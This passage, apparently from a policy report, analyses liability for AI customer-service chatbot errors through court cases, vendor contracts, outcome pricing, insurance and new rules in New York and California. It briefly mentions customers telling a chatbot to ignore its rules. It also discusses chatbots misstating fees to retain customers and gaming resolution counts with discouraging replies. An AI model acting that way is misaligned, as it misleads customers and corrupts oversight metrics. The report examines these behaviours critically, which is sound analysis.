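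In the Munich case, Google suggested that liability could make AI in search engines impossible. The court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this and that people could still use the search engine without the AI summaries.

For ordinary customer service, liability would probably narrow the use of AI rather than end it. The invented company's agent gets 1% of simple requests wrong. Full compensation, at $40 per error, would add 40 cents to the cost of a simple conversation, bringing it to $2.24, compared with $13.50 for an employee. The company would keep the agent for tracking parcels and explaining bills, and might move disputed refunds to employees until the agent improved.

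The calculation changes when mistakes are more expensive. If a mortgage-advice chatbot gave a wrong answer in one of every hundred conversations, and each wrong answer cost the customer $10,000, compensation would average $100 per conversation, and few banks would offer the service. Schneier and Sanders write that liability may make some uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and that they are "OK with this outcome."

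A company should have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes if the service survives only because customers absorb the losses. But some services do more good than harm and still couldn't afford to compensate the people they harm, because the provider earns nothing from the benefits. Suppose a charity's free chatbot helps 10,000 people claim benefits worth $300 each but costs another 100 people $500 each. The gains total $3 million and the losses $50,000, yet the charity may close the service if it has to cover those losses from donations. A bank or an airline has a much weaker case for an exemption, since it can pay for mistakes out of the money its chatbot saves.

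### An absurdly good offer

If a shop's chatbot offers a $900 coffee machine for $1, a customer who knew the offer was a mistake generally can't enforce it under English law. To claim for negligent misrepresentation, they would have to show that they reasonably relied on the offer. The Hangzhou case is similar, since few people would expect an app to owe them 100,000 yuan for giving wrong information about a campus.

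Air Canada's chatbot made a false offer that was easy to believe. The airline did offer reduced fares after a death, and a 90-day period for claiming the difference sounds like an ordinary rule. The more a false offer resembles the company's real ones, the stronger the customer's claim should be.

A court can also compensate a customer without enforcing the whole offer. Suppose a broadband company's chatbot promises new customers a $500 credit that doesn't exist, and someone pays a $60 exit fee to leave their old provider. If the promise is part of a contract, the customer can claim the $500. If it is only a negligent misrepresentation, the court tries to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, which could mean awarding only the $60. That smaller award is sensible when the offer was generous enough to raise some doubt but still believable. In Moffatt's case,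 the tribunal awarded roughly what the airline would have paid if it had honoured the chatbot's statement.

### A customer who tricks the chatbot

A customer who instructs a chatbot to ignore its rules and confirm a free flight hasn't been misled. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions in that case were neutral. According to a summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a database of Bavarian law, a court in a German copyright case accepted that control over an AI system's output can pass from the operator to a user who provokes that output, but found that simple prompts don't transfer control.

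But excluding every leading question would be a mistake. A worried passenger might ask, "I can still claim the discount after I fly, can't I?" The wording invites a yes, but the question is honest, and companies know that people talk this way. In the Munich case, the court held Google liable even though the word "scam" made the search rather leading. Google's own software had suggested adding that word to the company's name.

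Dishonesty is a better test than the wording of the question. A company that has kept the conversation can usually prove dishonesty, because the log will include any instruction to ignore the rules. An honest customer doesn't have the log and may need a screenshot like Moffatt's.

### A disclaimer beside the chat window

Many companies display a warning near the chat window that AI can make mistakes. Warnings helped the company in Hangzhou. The cases that companies lost don't show whether a disclaimer would have changed the outcome. The Canadian decision mentions no warning, the Munich court observed that the summaries contained none, and Aesthetify relied on what people supposedly know about AI in general rather than on a warning.

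A general disclaimer should do little to protect a company from liability for what its customer service chatbot says. It doesn't tell customers which answers are wrong, and it costs the company nothing, so a company that could escape liability this way would have little reason to improve the answers. An airline that invites customers to ask its chatbot about fares also can't reasonably expect them to ignore the reply.

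A specific warning is more useful than a general one. If the chatbot had replied, "I can't confirm the rules for claiming after travel, so please call this number before you book," Moffatt could have avoided the loss with one short call. The company would deserve credit for making the mistake easier to avoid. But if it attached the same warning to every answer, customers would soon stop reading it.

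### A correct page one click away

Air Canada had the correct rule on its website, and the chatbot's reply linked to it. The tribunal still found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The airline hadn't explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Aesthetify also lost, even though its profiles were accurate.

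These rulings make sense when the reply appears complete. A customer who has received a clear answer will often assume that a link offers more detail, not a contradiction. The case for them is weaker if the customer opened the page and read the correct rule, because they knew about the conflict before they paid. It is also weaker if the customer received a short contract summary before the sale, as in British telecoms, because reading it takes only a minute or two.

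Some legal systems let a court divide the loss when the customer was partly at fault. If a customer loses $120 because they believed a chatbot's price and ignored a clear contract summary, a court might hold them one-quarter responsible and award $90. The company would still pay for most of a mistake it could have prevented, and customers would have some reason to read important documents.

### Being liable and paying

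Moffatt won the case 15 months after applying for the reduced fare, and received nothing for the time spent on it. The effort may have been worthwhile for about C$650, but it rarely is for the smaller amounts that chatbot errors usually cost people.

Suppose a customer of the appliance company has an 80% chance of winning $40 for a ruined pump. If the case costs $125 in fees, which the company repays only if the customer wins, the customer can expect to gain

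0.8 × ($40 + $125) − $125 = $7.

If the claim takes two hours of the customer's time, worth $40, they are better off buying a new pump than pursuing it. A company that knows this can refuse to pay even when it expects to lose in court.

Regulators and consumer associations can act when individual customers won't, but their cases don't always compensate customers. In Hamm, the consumer association won an injunction and €260 for the cost of its warning letter. Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 if it repeats its chatbot's false statements. The judgment awarded nothing to any patient who had booked a treatment because of those statements.

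Clearer liability would still help the customers who do complain. If the law were clear enough that every justified complaint succeeded, rather than half, the invented company would compensate only 20% of wrong answers, up from 10%, because most customers still wouldn't complain. Its average cost per wrong answer would rise from $10 to $14, and it would still turn down the $30 improvement.

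## How contracts, pricing and insurance divide the loss among businesses

A company that has compensated a customer for its chatbot's mistake may try to recover the money from its vendor, and the vendor may seek it from the model developer. An insurer may also cover part of the loss. But the public contracts of some leading AI companies leave nearly all of the loss with the company that deployed the chatbot, and insurers have begun to exclude claims that involve generative AI.

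### A refund that the AI agent wrongly promised

Suppose the appliance company uses Fin, Intercom's AI agent. Fin tells a customer that she will get $600 back on an oven under a promotion that ended last month. She buys the oven because of this, and the company has to pay her the $600.

Whether Intercom shares the cost depends on the contract. In a warranty of accuracy, Intercom would promise that Fin's answers are correct, so the company using Fin could claim damages for a wrong one. An indemnity is a promise to cover another's loss, such as the cost of a customer's lawsuit. Contracts also contain exclusions, which rule out claims for some kinds of loss, and liability caps, which limit how much one side can owe the other.

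Intercom "makes no representations or warranties and provides no indemnities" for Fin's answers. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) do warrant that its services will work broadly as their documentation describes. If they don't, Intercom will try to correct the problem. If that is impractical, either side can end the subscription, and Intercom will refund the fees the subscribing business prepaid for the remaining period. Intercom's only indemnity covers claims that its software infringes someone's intellectual property.

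So the company probably can't recover the $600 unless a court sets some of these terms aside. It may get back the 99 cents Intercom charged for the conversation if the customer reopens the chat to ask about the money.

The contract also caps most of Intercom's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months. The cap matters more to small companies. If the appliance company paid for 700,000 conversations a year at 99 cents each, its cap would be $693,000. A shop on Fin's basic plan with 200 paid conversations a month would have a cap of about $2,370, even if a failure cost it $50,000.

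The deployer could even have to bear Intercom's losses. Intercom counts Fin's answers as the deployer's data, and the deployer is "solely responsible" for the accuracy of its data. The deployer also has to cover claims against Intercom that relate to this data, and the cap doesn't apply. If the oven customer sued Intercom instead of the shop, the shop might have to pay Intercom's legal costs and any damages.

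Intercom also tells deployers not to rely on Fin's answers, or encourage others to rely on them, without checking them independently. A shop that lets Fin answer customers directly can hardly do this, because no one at the shop sees each reply before the customer does.

Intercom's availability promise doesn't cover accuracy either. Under its *Service Level Agreement* (2025), Fin is available when it "can generate text responses", so it can meet this standard even if its answers are wrong.

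Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce, a business software company, agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). A new owner could change these terms.

### What model developers promise

A vendor, or a deployer that buys a model directly, would have similar trouble recovering money from a model developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* resemble Intercom's in most respects.

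| Contract term | Anthropic, as model developer | Intercom, as vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that answers are accurate | None | None |
| Indemnity for the business customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Cap on most liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Claims the business customer must cover | Those about its own or its users' data, or about prohibited uses | Those about its data, including Fin's answers |

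Anthropic also requires businesses to tell their users not to rely on a model's factual claims without checking them. This general warning may do little to protect an airline from a misled passenger, but it helps Anthropic argue that nobody should have relied on the answer.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, likewise limit its indemnity for model output to intellectual property claims. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, offered no warranty of accuracy and capped most liability at twelve months' fees. The cap didn't apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, an exception absent from Anthropic's terms. The August 2026 version still excluded indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*.

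Model developers have some reason to treat copyright and accuracy differently. They choose the training data, so they can judge the risk of infringement better than a shop can, but they don't know whether the shop's oven promotion has ended.

In March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, and 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation. The figures come from TermScout, a contract research firm, and Stanford's CodeX centre, but this report takes them from a summary by the website State of AI. They don't show what large companies negotiate in private.

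### Paying for each resolved conversation

Vendors used to charge mainly for each employee who used their software. Some now charge for results, so they already bear a small part of the cost when an AI agent fails.

Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for Fin, its AI agent. The most important kind of outcome is a resolution. Intercom counts one when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or, after that answer, "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". It assumes a resolution if the customer is silent for 24 hours. The table in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* shows how this works and includes a case described by Sher.

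| What happens | Does the deployer pay? |
|---|---|
| The customer replies "that helped" | Yes |
| The customer says nothing for 24 hours after an answer | Yes |
| A frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
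| The customer asks for a person and Fin transfers them under its default rules | No |
| The customer asks for a person, then goes silent when the system asks for more details | Yes |
| Fin transfers the customer because the deployer's own procedure requires it | Yes |

Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter version, in which the deployer pays only if the customer confirms the answer worked, but Intercom's own billing rules contradict this.

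In the earlier example of 100 conversations, the system solved 45 problems and 25 customers gave up. If everyone who gave up did so after an answer, Intercom would charge for 70 conversations:

70 × $0.99 = $69.30.

Of this, $24.75 would be for customers who gave up. At a million conversations a year, the company would pay $247,500 for these failures. But it might not object, because each time a customer gives up, it also saves the $13.50 that help from an employee would cost.

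### How a repeat-contact test would change the bill

The contract could instead cancel the charge if the customer contacts the company about the same problem within seven days, through any channel. If 10 of the 25 customers who gave up contacted the company again in that time, the bill would fall from $69.30 to $59.40. This would give the vendor a reason to care whether its answers worked after the chat ended.

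The vendor and the deployer would have to agree on how to count repeat contacts. The deployer would need to match phone calls to earlier chats and would pay less for each match, so the vendor might want to check the records. The length of the test also matters, because some customers need more than a week to discover that a promised refund isn't coming.

The vendor would still earn money from the other 15 customers. Reviewers could catch wrong answers that customers believed by checking a random sample against the company's policies, then reduce the bill in proportion to the errors. Even then, the vendor would lose only 99 cents for a mistake that costs society $50. Deducting $10 per wrong answer would give it a much stronger reason to improve.

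Charging only for resolutions can also discourage a vendor from handing difficult cases to employees. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. A wrong answer costs society $50, so answering carries an expected loss of

0.4 × $50 = $20.

An employee would cost $13.50, so the agent should hand over the question if the employee would almost certainly answer it correctly. But the vendor earns its 99 cents only if the agent answers, which gives it a reason to avoid transfers. Intercom reduces this problem by also charging 99 cents when the deployer's procedure calls for a transfer. A shop could therefore instruct Intercom's agent, Fin, to send every disputed refund to an employee without reducing Intercom's income.

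Sierra also charges by outcome, but it doesn't publish a standard price or definition of an outcome. Sierra says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that "in most cases" it charges nothing if a conversation is unresolved or goes to an employee. According to Sierra's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the company and each customer agree on the outcomes and how to count them in a private offer. Some of its contracts may already include a repeat-contact test.

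Sierra argues that this kind of pricing aligns its interests with the deployer's. It does so better than a fixed fee, which the vendor earns however badly the conversations go. But the deployer's interests aren't always the customer's. One outcome Sierra mentions is a saved cancellation. If an AI agent tells a broadband customer that leaving will cost £200 when the fee is £100, and the customer stays, the vendor and the broadband company both gain from the mistake.

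### What insurance covers

An ordinary American general liability policy covers injuries, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. A false promise of a refund usually causes only financial loss, so the policy probably wouldn't have covered it even before insurers began to exclude AI-related claims.

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. The broadest removes all three kinds of cover, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A narrower form from Insurance Services Office, the part of the analytics firm Verisk that writes standard policy wording, applies only to "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for injuries and property damage from policies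 on a company's products and completed work.

These exclusions would matter if a chatbot's advice caused physical damage. If the cleaning fluid that ruined the customer's coffee machine had also leaked and damaged the kitchen floor, a general liability policy might have paid for the floor, unless it contained the broadest exclusion. The exclusions define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. They probably don't apply to a rule-based chatbot with fixed replies, so a company that replaces one with a generative chatbot could lose some of its cover.

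The exclusions are optional, but insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

A claim over a false refund promise is more likely to fall under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from mistakes in a company's services. Fenwick, a law firm, says the version for technology companies could cover software errors even if it doesn't mention AI, which may help a vendor more than a shop. Fenwick adds that insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, and that they exclude it more often than they cover it. The American insurer W.R. Berkley has gone furthest, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from AI.

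Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI mistakes. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. It covers legal costs and damages when someone sues a company over harm from an AI tool that performed worse than expected.

How much the insurance covers depends largely on what counts as "expected." Suppose the appliance company and its insurer expect the AI agent to be wrong in 5% of conversations. If the error rate stays at 5%, the company still pays the claims arising from its 50,000 wrong answers. If a software update raises the rate to 12%, the policy might cover the resulting claims. This would protect the company from a sudden failure while leaving it with a reason to reduce its ordinary errors.

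Even a policy that covered every error might not pay for the oven. Liability policies often have a deductible, the part of a loss that the company pays itself, and with a $10,000 deductible, the company would pay the whole $600. Insurance is more useful when thousands of customers sue over the same mistake.

### Why insurance may not make companies more careful

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be accurate. Without insurance, the appliance company's $900,000 improvement would save it $300,000, made up of $4 in compensation and $6 in lost business for each of 30,000 wrong answers. If an insurer paid all the compensation for a flat premium, the company would save only the lost business:

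30,000 × $6 = $180,000.

A premium tied to the measured error rate would restore the incentive to reduce errors. At $4 per wrong answer, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would be $200,000 at a 5% error rate and $80,000 at 2%. By moving from 5% to 2%, the company would save $120,000 on its premium and $180,000 in lost business, bringing its total saving back to $300,000.

That is still far less than the improvement costs. The insurer pays only when customers claim and win, so even an accurate premium leaves out the losses of customers who never complain. An insurer could test the agent, find all 50,000 wrong answers and still charge for only the 5,000 it expects to lead to compensation.

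Insurers could also help by comparing vendors. An insurer that covers hundreds of deployers might notice that one vendor's agents cause unusually many claims, and charge deployers more to insure them. A small shop could then learn from its premium that a vendor's agents are riskier than others, which it couldn't find out for itself.

### Dividing the work of preventing errors

The deployer can usually prevent a mistake at the lowest cost, but sometimes the vendor or model developer can. Intercom, for example, trains some of the models behind Fin on conversations from its customers, though only the deployer knows when its promotions end.

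Splitting every loss equally can leave a business with too little incentive to prevent errors. Suppose each error costs the two businesses together $40 in compensation. The deployer can prevent some errors by updating its documents, at $15 per error, and the vendor can prevent others by improving its software, at $25 per error. With an equal split, each business saves only $20 for every error it prevents, so the deployer would update its documents but the vendor wouldn't improve its software. If each paid the full $40 for the errors it could have prevented, the vendor would improve its software too.

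The logs could often show which business caused the error. If the agent relied on an out-of-date passage in the deployer's documents, the deployer should bear the loss. If the passage was correct and the answer contradicted it, the vendor should usually pay. Cases where the search found the wrong passage are harder to decide, because the search may have been poor or the documents badly organised.

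The deployer should still pay for some of the model's own mistakes. Once a deployer knows about a problem that it can correct with an instruction or a filter, as Aesthetify did, it has little excuse for leaving the problem to the model developer.

Fixing some mistakes, though, requires a better model. Suppose a model often confuses the date of purchase with the date of delivery, and correcting this would cost its developer $1 million. If 500 deployers each pay $5,000 a year in compensation for the mistake, the correction would save them a total of $2.5 million in the first year. But no single deployer would pay $1 million to save $5,000 a year, and the developer owes them nothing for the mistake.

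Major developers don't warrant that their models' answers are accurate, but they may still correct errors to attract business. Models have improved greatly on customer-service tests since 2024.

### When businesses can bargain

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law first makes bear the loss. If a vendor can prevent an error for $25 and the deployer would otherwise lose $40, the deployer can pay the vendor $30 to prevent it. Both are better off, so the law doesn't need to make the vendor liable to get the error prevented.

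This argument is fairly convincing for large companies. Liberty Global, Virgin Media O2's co-owner, could ask Sierra for test results, financial penalties and a higher cap. It can afford lawyers to write the contract and engineers to check whether Sierra complies with it.

A small shop that pays Intercom about $2,370 a year will probably accept the standard terms, because hiring a lawyer to negotiate could easily cost more than the contract is worth. If the shop later has a dispute with the vendor, arbitration could cost more than the loss.

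A shop may also struggle to find out how accurate Intercom's Fin is before buying it. Intercom's terms treat information about the performance of its services as confidential and forbid customers from publishing it. The usual cap on liability doesn't protect a customer who breaks that ban, so a shop that tested Fin and posted the error rate online could owe more than Intercom would for the errors.

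Small companies get some protection without negotiating. Under its public pricing, Intercom gives every company a refund when a customer returns to the same chat. Small companies also benefit when large ones persuade a vendor to improve software they all use.

Even if every business could bargain freely, the customer would have no part in the agreement. If the appliance company's vendor could prevent an error for $25, the company would refuse to pay that much because the error costs it only $10, and the customer would still get the wrong answer.

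## Rules that could give companies a reason to be accurate

Customers have no part in the agreement between a deployer and its vendor on who pays for wrong answers. If competition doesn't protect customers either, rules may be needed. Each wrong answer costs society $50 but costs the invented company only $10, and the company won't buy its $900,000 improvement until its own cost reaches $30 per wrong answer.

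A rule can make wrong answers more expensive for companies by penalising errors directly, helping customers notice them, making compensation more likely or increasing each payment. The new rules on automated customer service mostly concern access to a person, which mainly helps customers who already know that something is wrong. Rules that require compensation would put more pressure on companies to be accurate, but lawmakers have mostly used them for other problems, such as broken broadband and bank fraud.

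### New York City's proposal

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed a rule on automated customer service. The city's administration calls it the first of its kind in the country, according to Sundaram. It would cover any company that does business in the city, wherever it is based. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that the rule would apply to phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and that companies would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person.

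The most direct provision would, according to Brinsa, make it a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice for a company to offer customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" give unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. A single mistake probably wouldn't break this rule, but a chatbot that gave everyone the wrong returns deadline for months might.

The fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Their effect depends on what the city counts as one violation. If it treated a faulty chatbot as a single violation, a large company could ignore the fine. If each misled customer counted separately, the fines could change the company's decision. Adding $20 to the average cost of 50,000 wrong answers would take $1 million a year, or about

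$1,000,000 ÷ $3,500 ≈ 286 fines.

The city would have to penalise only about one wrong answer in 175, but it would first have to find them.

Companies would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, including those who never complained. This matters most when a company wrongly refuses refunds. The invented company gains $30,000 from 1,000 such refusals, after compensating 100 customers and losing some business. If the city made it repay the other 900, it would owe $36,000, more than it gained.

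Another clause extends well beyond customer service. Relying on a technology would be no defence to a violation of any law or rule that the department enforces. The department and two other city agencies had already taken this position in a joint statement, which DCWP's *Advocacy* page dates October 1, 2026, writing that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive statement "because it was generated by a chatbot". The joint statement set no new legal standard, but the proposal would make the principle a binding rule.

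The main weakness is enforcement. Protect Borrowers' *Holding Corporations Accountable by Empowering Everyday New Yorkers* (2026) says that only the department can enforce the city's consumer protection law, and argues that residents should be able to sue too. A customer who lost $40 would therefore depend on the department to act, which it may well do. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement, citing the department's larger budget and staff.

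The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the starting date would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then get a transition period. The department's recent rule on cancelling subscriptions gives a rough idea of the pace. The city gave notice of that rule on March 25, 2026, and adopted it with few changes on July 10, and it took effect on October 1, according to National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026). At that pace, the city would adopt the customer service rule in early February 2027, and it would take effect in late April.

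### Rights to reach a person

Under the New York proposal, a company would be presumed to be breaking the rule if its automated system offered no way to reach a person. The company could rebut this presumption by proving that its service is fair. This would shift the burden of proof to the company from the customer or regulator, who usually has to show that a system traps people.

Other places have gone further and made access to a person a duty.

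| Place | Who must comply | What the customer can get | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City (proposal) | Companies doing business in the city | One step to join a queue for a person, or an alternative such as a callback | Not yet set |
| California, AB 1609 | Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | January 1, 2027 |
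| European Union, Directive 2023/2673 | Firms that sell financial services at a distance with online tools | A person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards | June 19, 2026 |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms | A person on request, with a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes | In force since December 2025, with 12 months to adapt |

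Rules requiring companies to offer customers a human representative are older than language models. Washington State's *WAC 480-120-133* requires telecom companies' automated phone systems to offer callers a live representative within the first 60 seconds of the recorded message.

California's lawmakers described the problem in terms close to the cost model. A chatbot saves the company money but takes consumers' time and frustrates them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of AB 1609. The committee also cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. A communications workers' union sponsored the bill, so jobs were also part of the motive.

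AB 1609 covers disclosure, waiting times and contact details, but it doesn't require a chatbot's answers to be correct (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). A chatbot could wrongly refuse a refund and still comply, as long as it didn't pretend to be human and the customer could ask for a person, though a customer who believed the refusal wouldn't ask.

The law can still make errors more expensive for companies. Suppose it led 80% of customers who notice a mistake to complain, instead of 50%. The invented company would then receive 16,000 complaints instead of 10,000. If half still succeeded, p would rise from 0.10 to 0.16. Each complaint also costs the company $13.50 in employee time.

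| Cost per wrong answer | Before | With easy access to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $4.00 | $6.40 |
| Lost business | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Employees' time | $2.70 | $4.32 |
| Total | $12.70 | $16.72 |

The company's cost rises by about a third but remains well below $30. Access to a person would help customers caught in loops, who know they need help, more than it would help those who received a plausible false answer. It would also stop the company from saving $1.35 million a year by hiding its phone number.

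Companies can comply with these rules without helping customers much. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) reported that New York businesses would have to connect people to an employee quickly, but the draft lets a company choose from seven alternatives, including an email address or a contact form, if nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long. A company with very few employees would always have a long queue, so it could send most people to the form. Brinsa adds that the employee may have no power to reverse a charge.

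California's limits are stricter, but a company need only make a "good faith effort" to meet them, and "commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance are enough. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) had named healthcare and disputed debts among the subjects where endless automated replies do the most harm.

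Businesses objected mainly to the time limits. In April 2026 the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), warned that they would rush employees and cause "unforced errors". The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued that an earlier version, which gave companies five minutes to connect a customer, was too rigid. An employee with a long queue may indeed hurry through a difficult dispute. The final law reduces this risk by allowing 15 minutes or an appointment instead. Customers with complicated problems may prefer an appointment, provided the company keeps it.

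### What companies would have to count

New York's draft would also require yearly counts of resolved conversations and of customers who returned within 72 hours. The two counts can be used to check each other, because a company that ends conversations early may report more resolutions but should also see more customers coming back.

Companies could still improve both numbers without improving their answers. If a case counts as "resolved" when the customer stops writing, a chatbot can raise the first number by giving long, discouraging replies. A company could also ask "Did I answer your question?" straight after promising a refund, before the customer can know whether the money will arrive.

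A company can easily avoid the 72-hour count. Its chatbot could tell everyone to allow five working days before asking again, so that most unhappy customers return too late to be counted. The company might also fail to recognise that someone who chats without logging in on Monday is the same person who phones on Tuesday. In the trial by Stoianov and colleagues, the new agent's advantage over the older bot in repeat contacts shrank between the second and the fifth day, so the length of the period can affect a comparison even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

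The draft also requires companies to log what happens when customers ask for help, including whether they reach a person, join a queue or receive an alternative. The logs don't show whether anyone corrected the charge or returned the call, as Brinsa points out, so a company could keep complete logs while leaving many problems unsolved.

Checking a random sample of conversations would be harder to game. If outside reviewers compared 1,000 conversations with the company's policies and account records, they could estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a 2% rate. At ten minutes per conversation and $30 an hour, the review would cost

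1,000 × (10 ÷ 60) × $30 = $5,000.

The reviewers would have to choose the conversations themselves, because a company that chose them could leave out the ones with wrong answers. They would also need to know how the company treated similar customers, or they might miss a wrongly refused refund. Even a careful review would miss some errors, but unlike a count of complaints, it could find errors customers never noticed.

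Measuring a chatbot's error rate doesn't compensate anyone, and it puts little pressure on a company unless the rate is published. Published error rates could help customers choose between banks or broadband providers, so mistakes could lose a company more business. Regulators could also use the rates to decide which companies to investigate. But companies that handle difficult requests would look worse than companies that mostly track parcels, so companies would need to report separate rates for difficult and simple requests. Otherwise a company could lower its published error rate by not letting its chatbot discuss disputes.

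### Automatic compensation

Automatic compensation requires a company to pay without waiting for a complaint, so customers receive money even if they didn't notice the error. Under Britain's broadband scheme, which started in April 2019, participating companies automatically pay customers fixed amounts for slow repairs, missed engineer appointments and late installations.

Ofcom's 2017 estimates show how few customers had received anything before. Broadband and landline customers suffered these problems about 7.2 million times a year, and companies paid compensation in about 1.1 million cases. That is a compensation rate of

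1.1 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 0.15,

not far above the 0.10 in the worked example. Ofcom expected payments to rise about ninefold under the scheme, from £16 million a year to £142 million. These were forecasts rather than results, but they show how much companies can save when customers have to ask.

For the invented company, full automatic compensation would raise p to 1. Its cost per wrong answer would be

$40 + $6 = $46.

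The $900,000 improvement would then save the company 30,000 × $46 = $1.38 million, so the company would buy it and come out $480,000 ahead. If compensated customers stopped leaving, the company would save only $40 per error, or $1.2 million in total, which is still more than the improvement costs. Customers would still lose $10 worth of time on each error, because the payment covers only the money they lose.

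Chatbot errors are hard to find. A broadband company can measure how long a line was down, but there is no similar automatic measurement to show that a chatbot gave the wrong returns deadline. The scheme also relies on the customer reporting the fault, and a chatbot may fail to log that report.

Some chatbot errors are easier to detect than others. Software could recheck every refused refund by comparing the order date with the returns policy, and it could search conversations for promised credits that never reached an account. False statements about a contract would be harder to find, and harder still to link to a loss. Suppose the company automatically compensated half of its wrong answers and 10% of the rest:

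p = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The company's cost would rise to $28 per error, just short of the $30 needed to give it a reason to be accurate. Even an incomplete scheme could therefore provide much of the incentive, especially if it covered refused refunds, which the company otherwise has a reason to leave uncorrected.

California has taken a related approach with food delivery apps. Under the state's AB 578, an app can deny a refund only if it has evidence of fraud or can show that the customer was responsible, according to Contact Center Pipeline. It also has to refund the original form of payment instead of giving app credit, and offer a person when automated systems can't solve the problem. The customer still has to ask for the refund, but the company can't keep the money simply because the customer lacks proof.

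### What happened when British banks had to repay fraud victims

Britain's rules on bank-transfer fraud offer some evidence of what happens when companies must compensate customers. In these frauds, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder with a new account number. Because the customer authorises the payment, banks could once refuse compensation more easily. Since October 7, 2024, they have had to repay most individuals and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim.

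The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a stronger reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Banks can refuse to reimburse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, although the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. They can also deduct up to £100 from each claim.

Compensation rose under the new rules. Large banks repaid about 67% of the money lost to these frauds in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In the first nine months of the rules, banks repaid about 88% of covered losses. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of banks and claims, so the rules may not account for all of the increase.

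It is less clear whether the rules reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rules applied only in the last three months of 2024. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, but losses were 12% higher. Criminals change their methods, and banks had other reasons to fight fraud, so these numbers don't show how much of the change came from the rules.

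This kind of incentive should work better for chatbot errors than for fraud, because a bank can't control a criminal but does control its chatbot, its documents and the requests it sends to employees. An error may also be easier to prove, because the bank has a record of what the chatbot wrote.

### Ombudsman fees

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges a firm for most cases that customers bring against it, whichever side wins. In 2025 the fee was £650 per case after the first three in a year. A bank that refuses a £30 claim may therefore have to pay £650, even if the refusal was correct.

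Suppose the invented company paid an $800 fee for each complaint that reached the ombudsman. If 1% of its 10,000 complaints did, the fees would total $80,000, or $1.60 per wrong answer. At the 7.1% referral rate in Wark's report on Australian telecoms, they would total $568,000, or $11.36 per wrong answer. The rate for small chatbot errors is probably much closer to 1%, since few people would take a $40 dispute to an ombudsman.

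The fee may have more effect on complaints that never get that far. A company that knows it could lose $800 has a good reason to pay a justified $40 claim immediately. If it paid all 10,000 complaints, p would double to 0.2. The 40,000 customers who didn't notice the error or didn't complain would still not be paid.

Fees can also push companies into paying claims when they owe nothing. If a professional claims firm files hundreds of weak complaints, settling them can be cheaper than defending them. The ombudsman responded in April 2025 by charging such firms £250 per case after their first ten in a year, and refunding most of it if the customer wins. This seems a sensible compromise because it discourages mass complaints, while an individual with a real £30 loss can still complain for free.

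### Group claims and multiplied damages

A group claim lets many customers share the cost of a case that none would bring alone. If a chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of $40, each customer has little reason to sue, but together they are owed $40,000. AI customer service may suit group claims unusually well because a chatbot can make the same mistake in thousands of conversations, and lawyers should be able to identify the affected customers from the company's logs. If employees had made the mistakes, lawyers would have to prove what many different employees told their customers.

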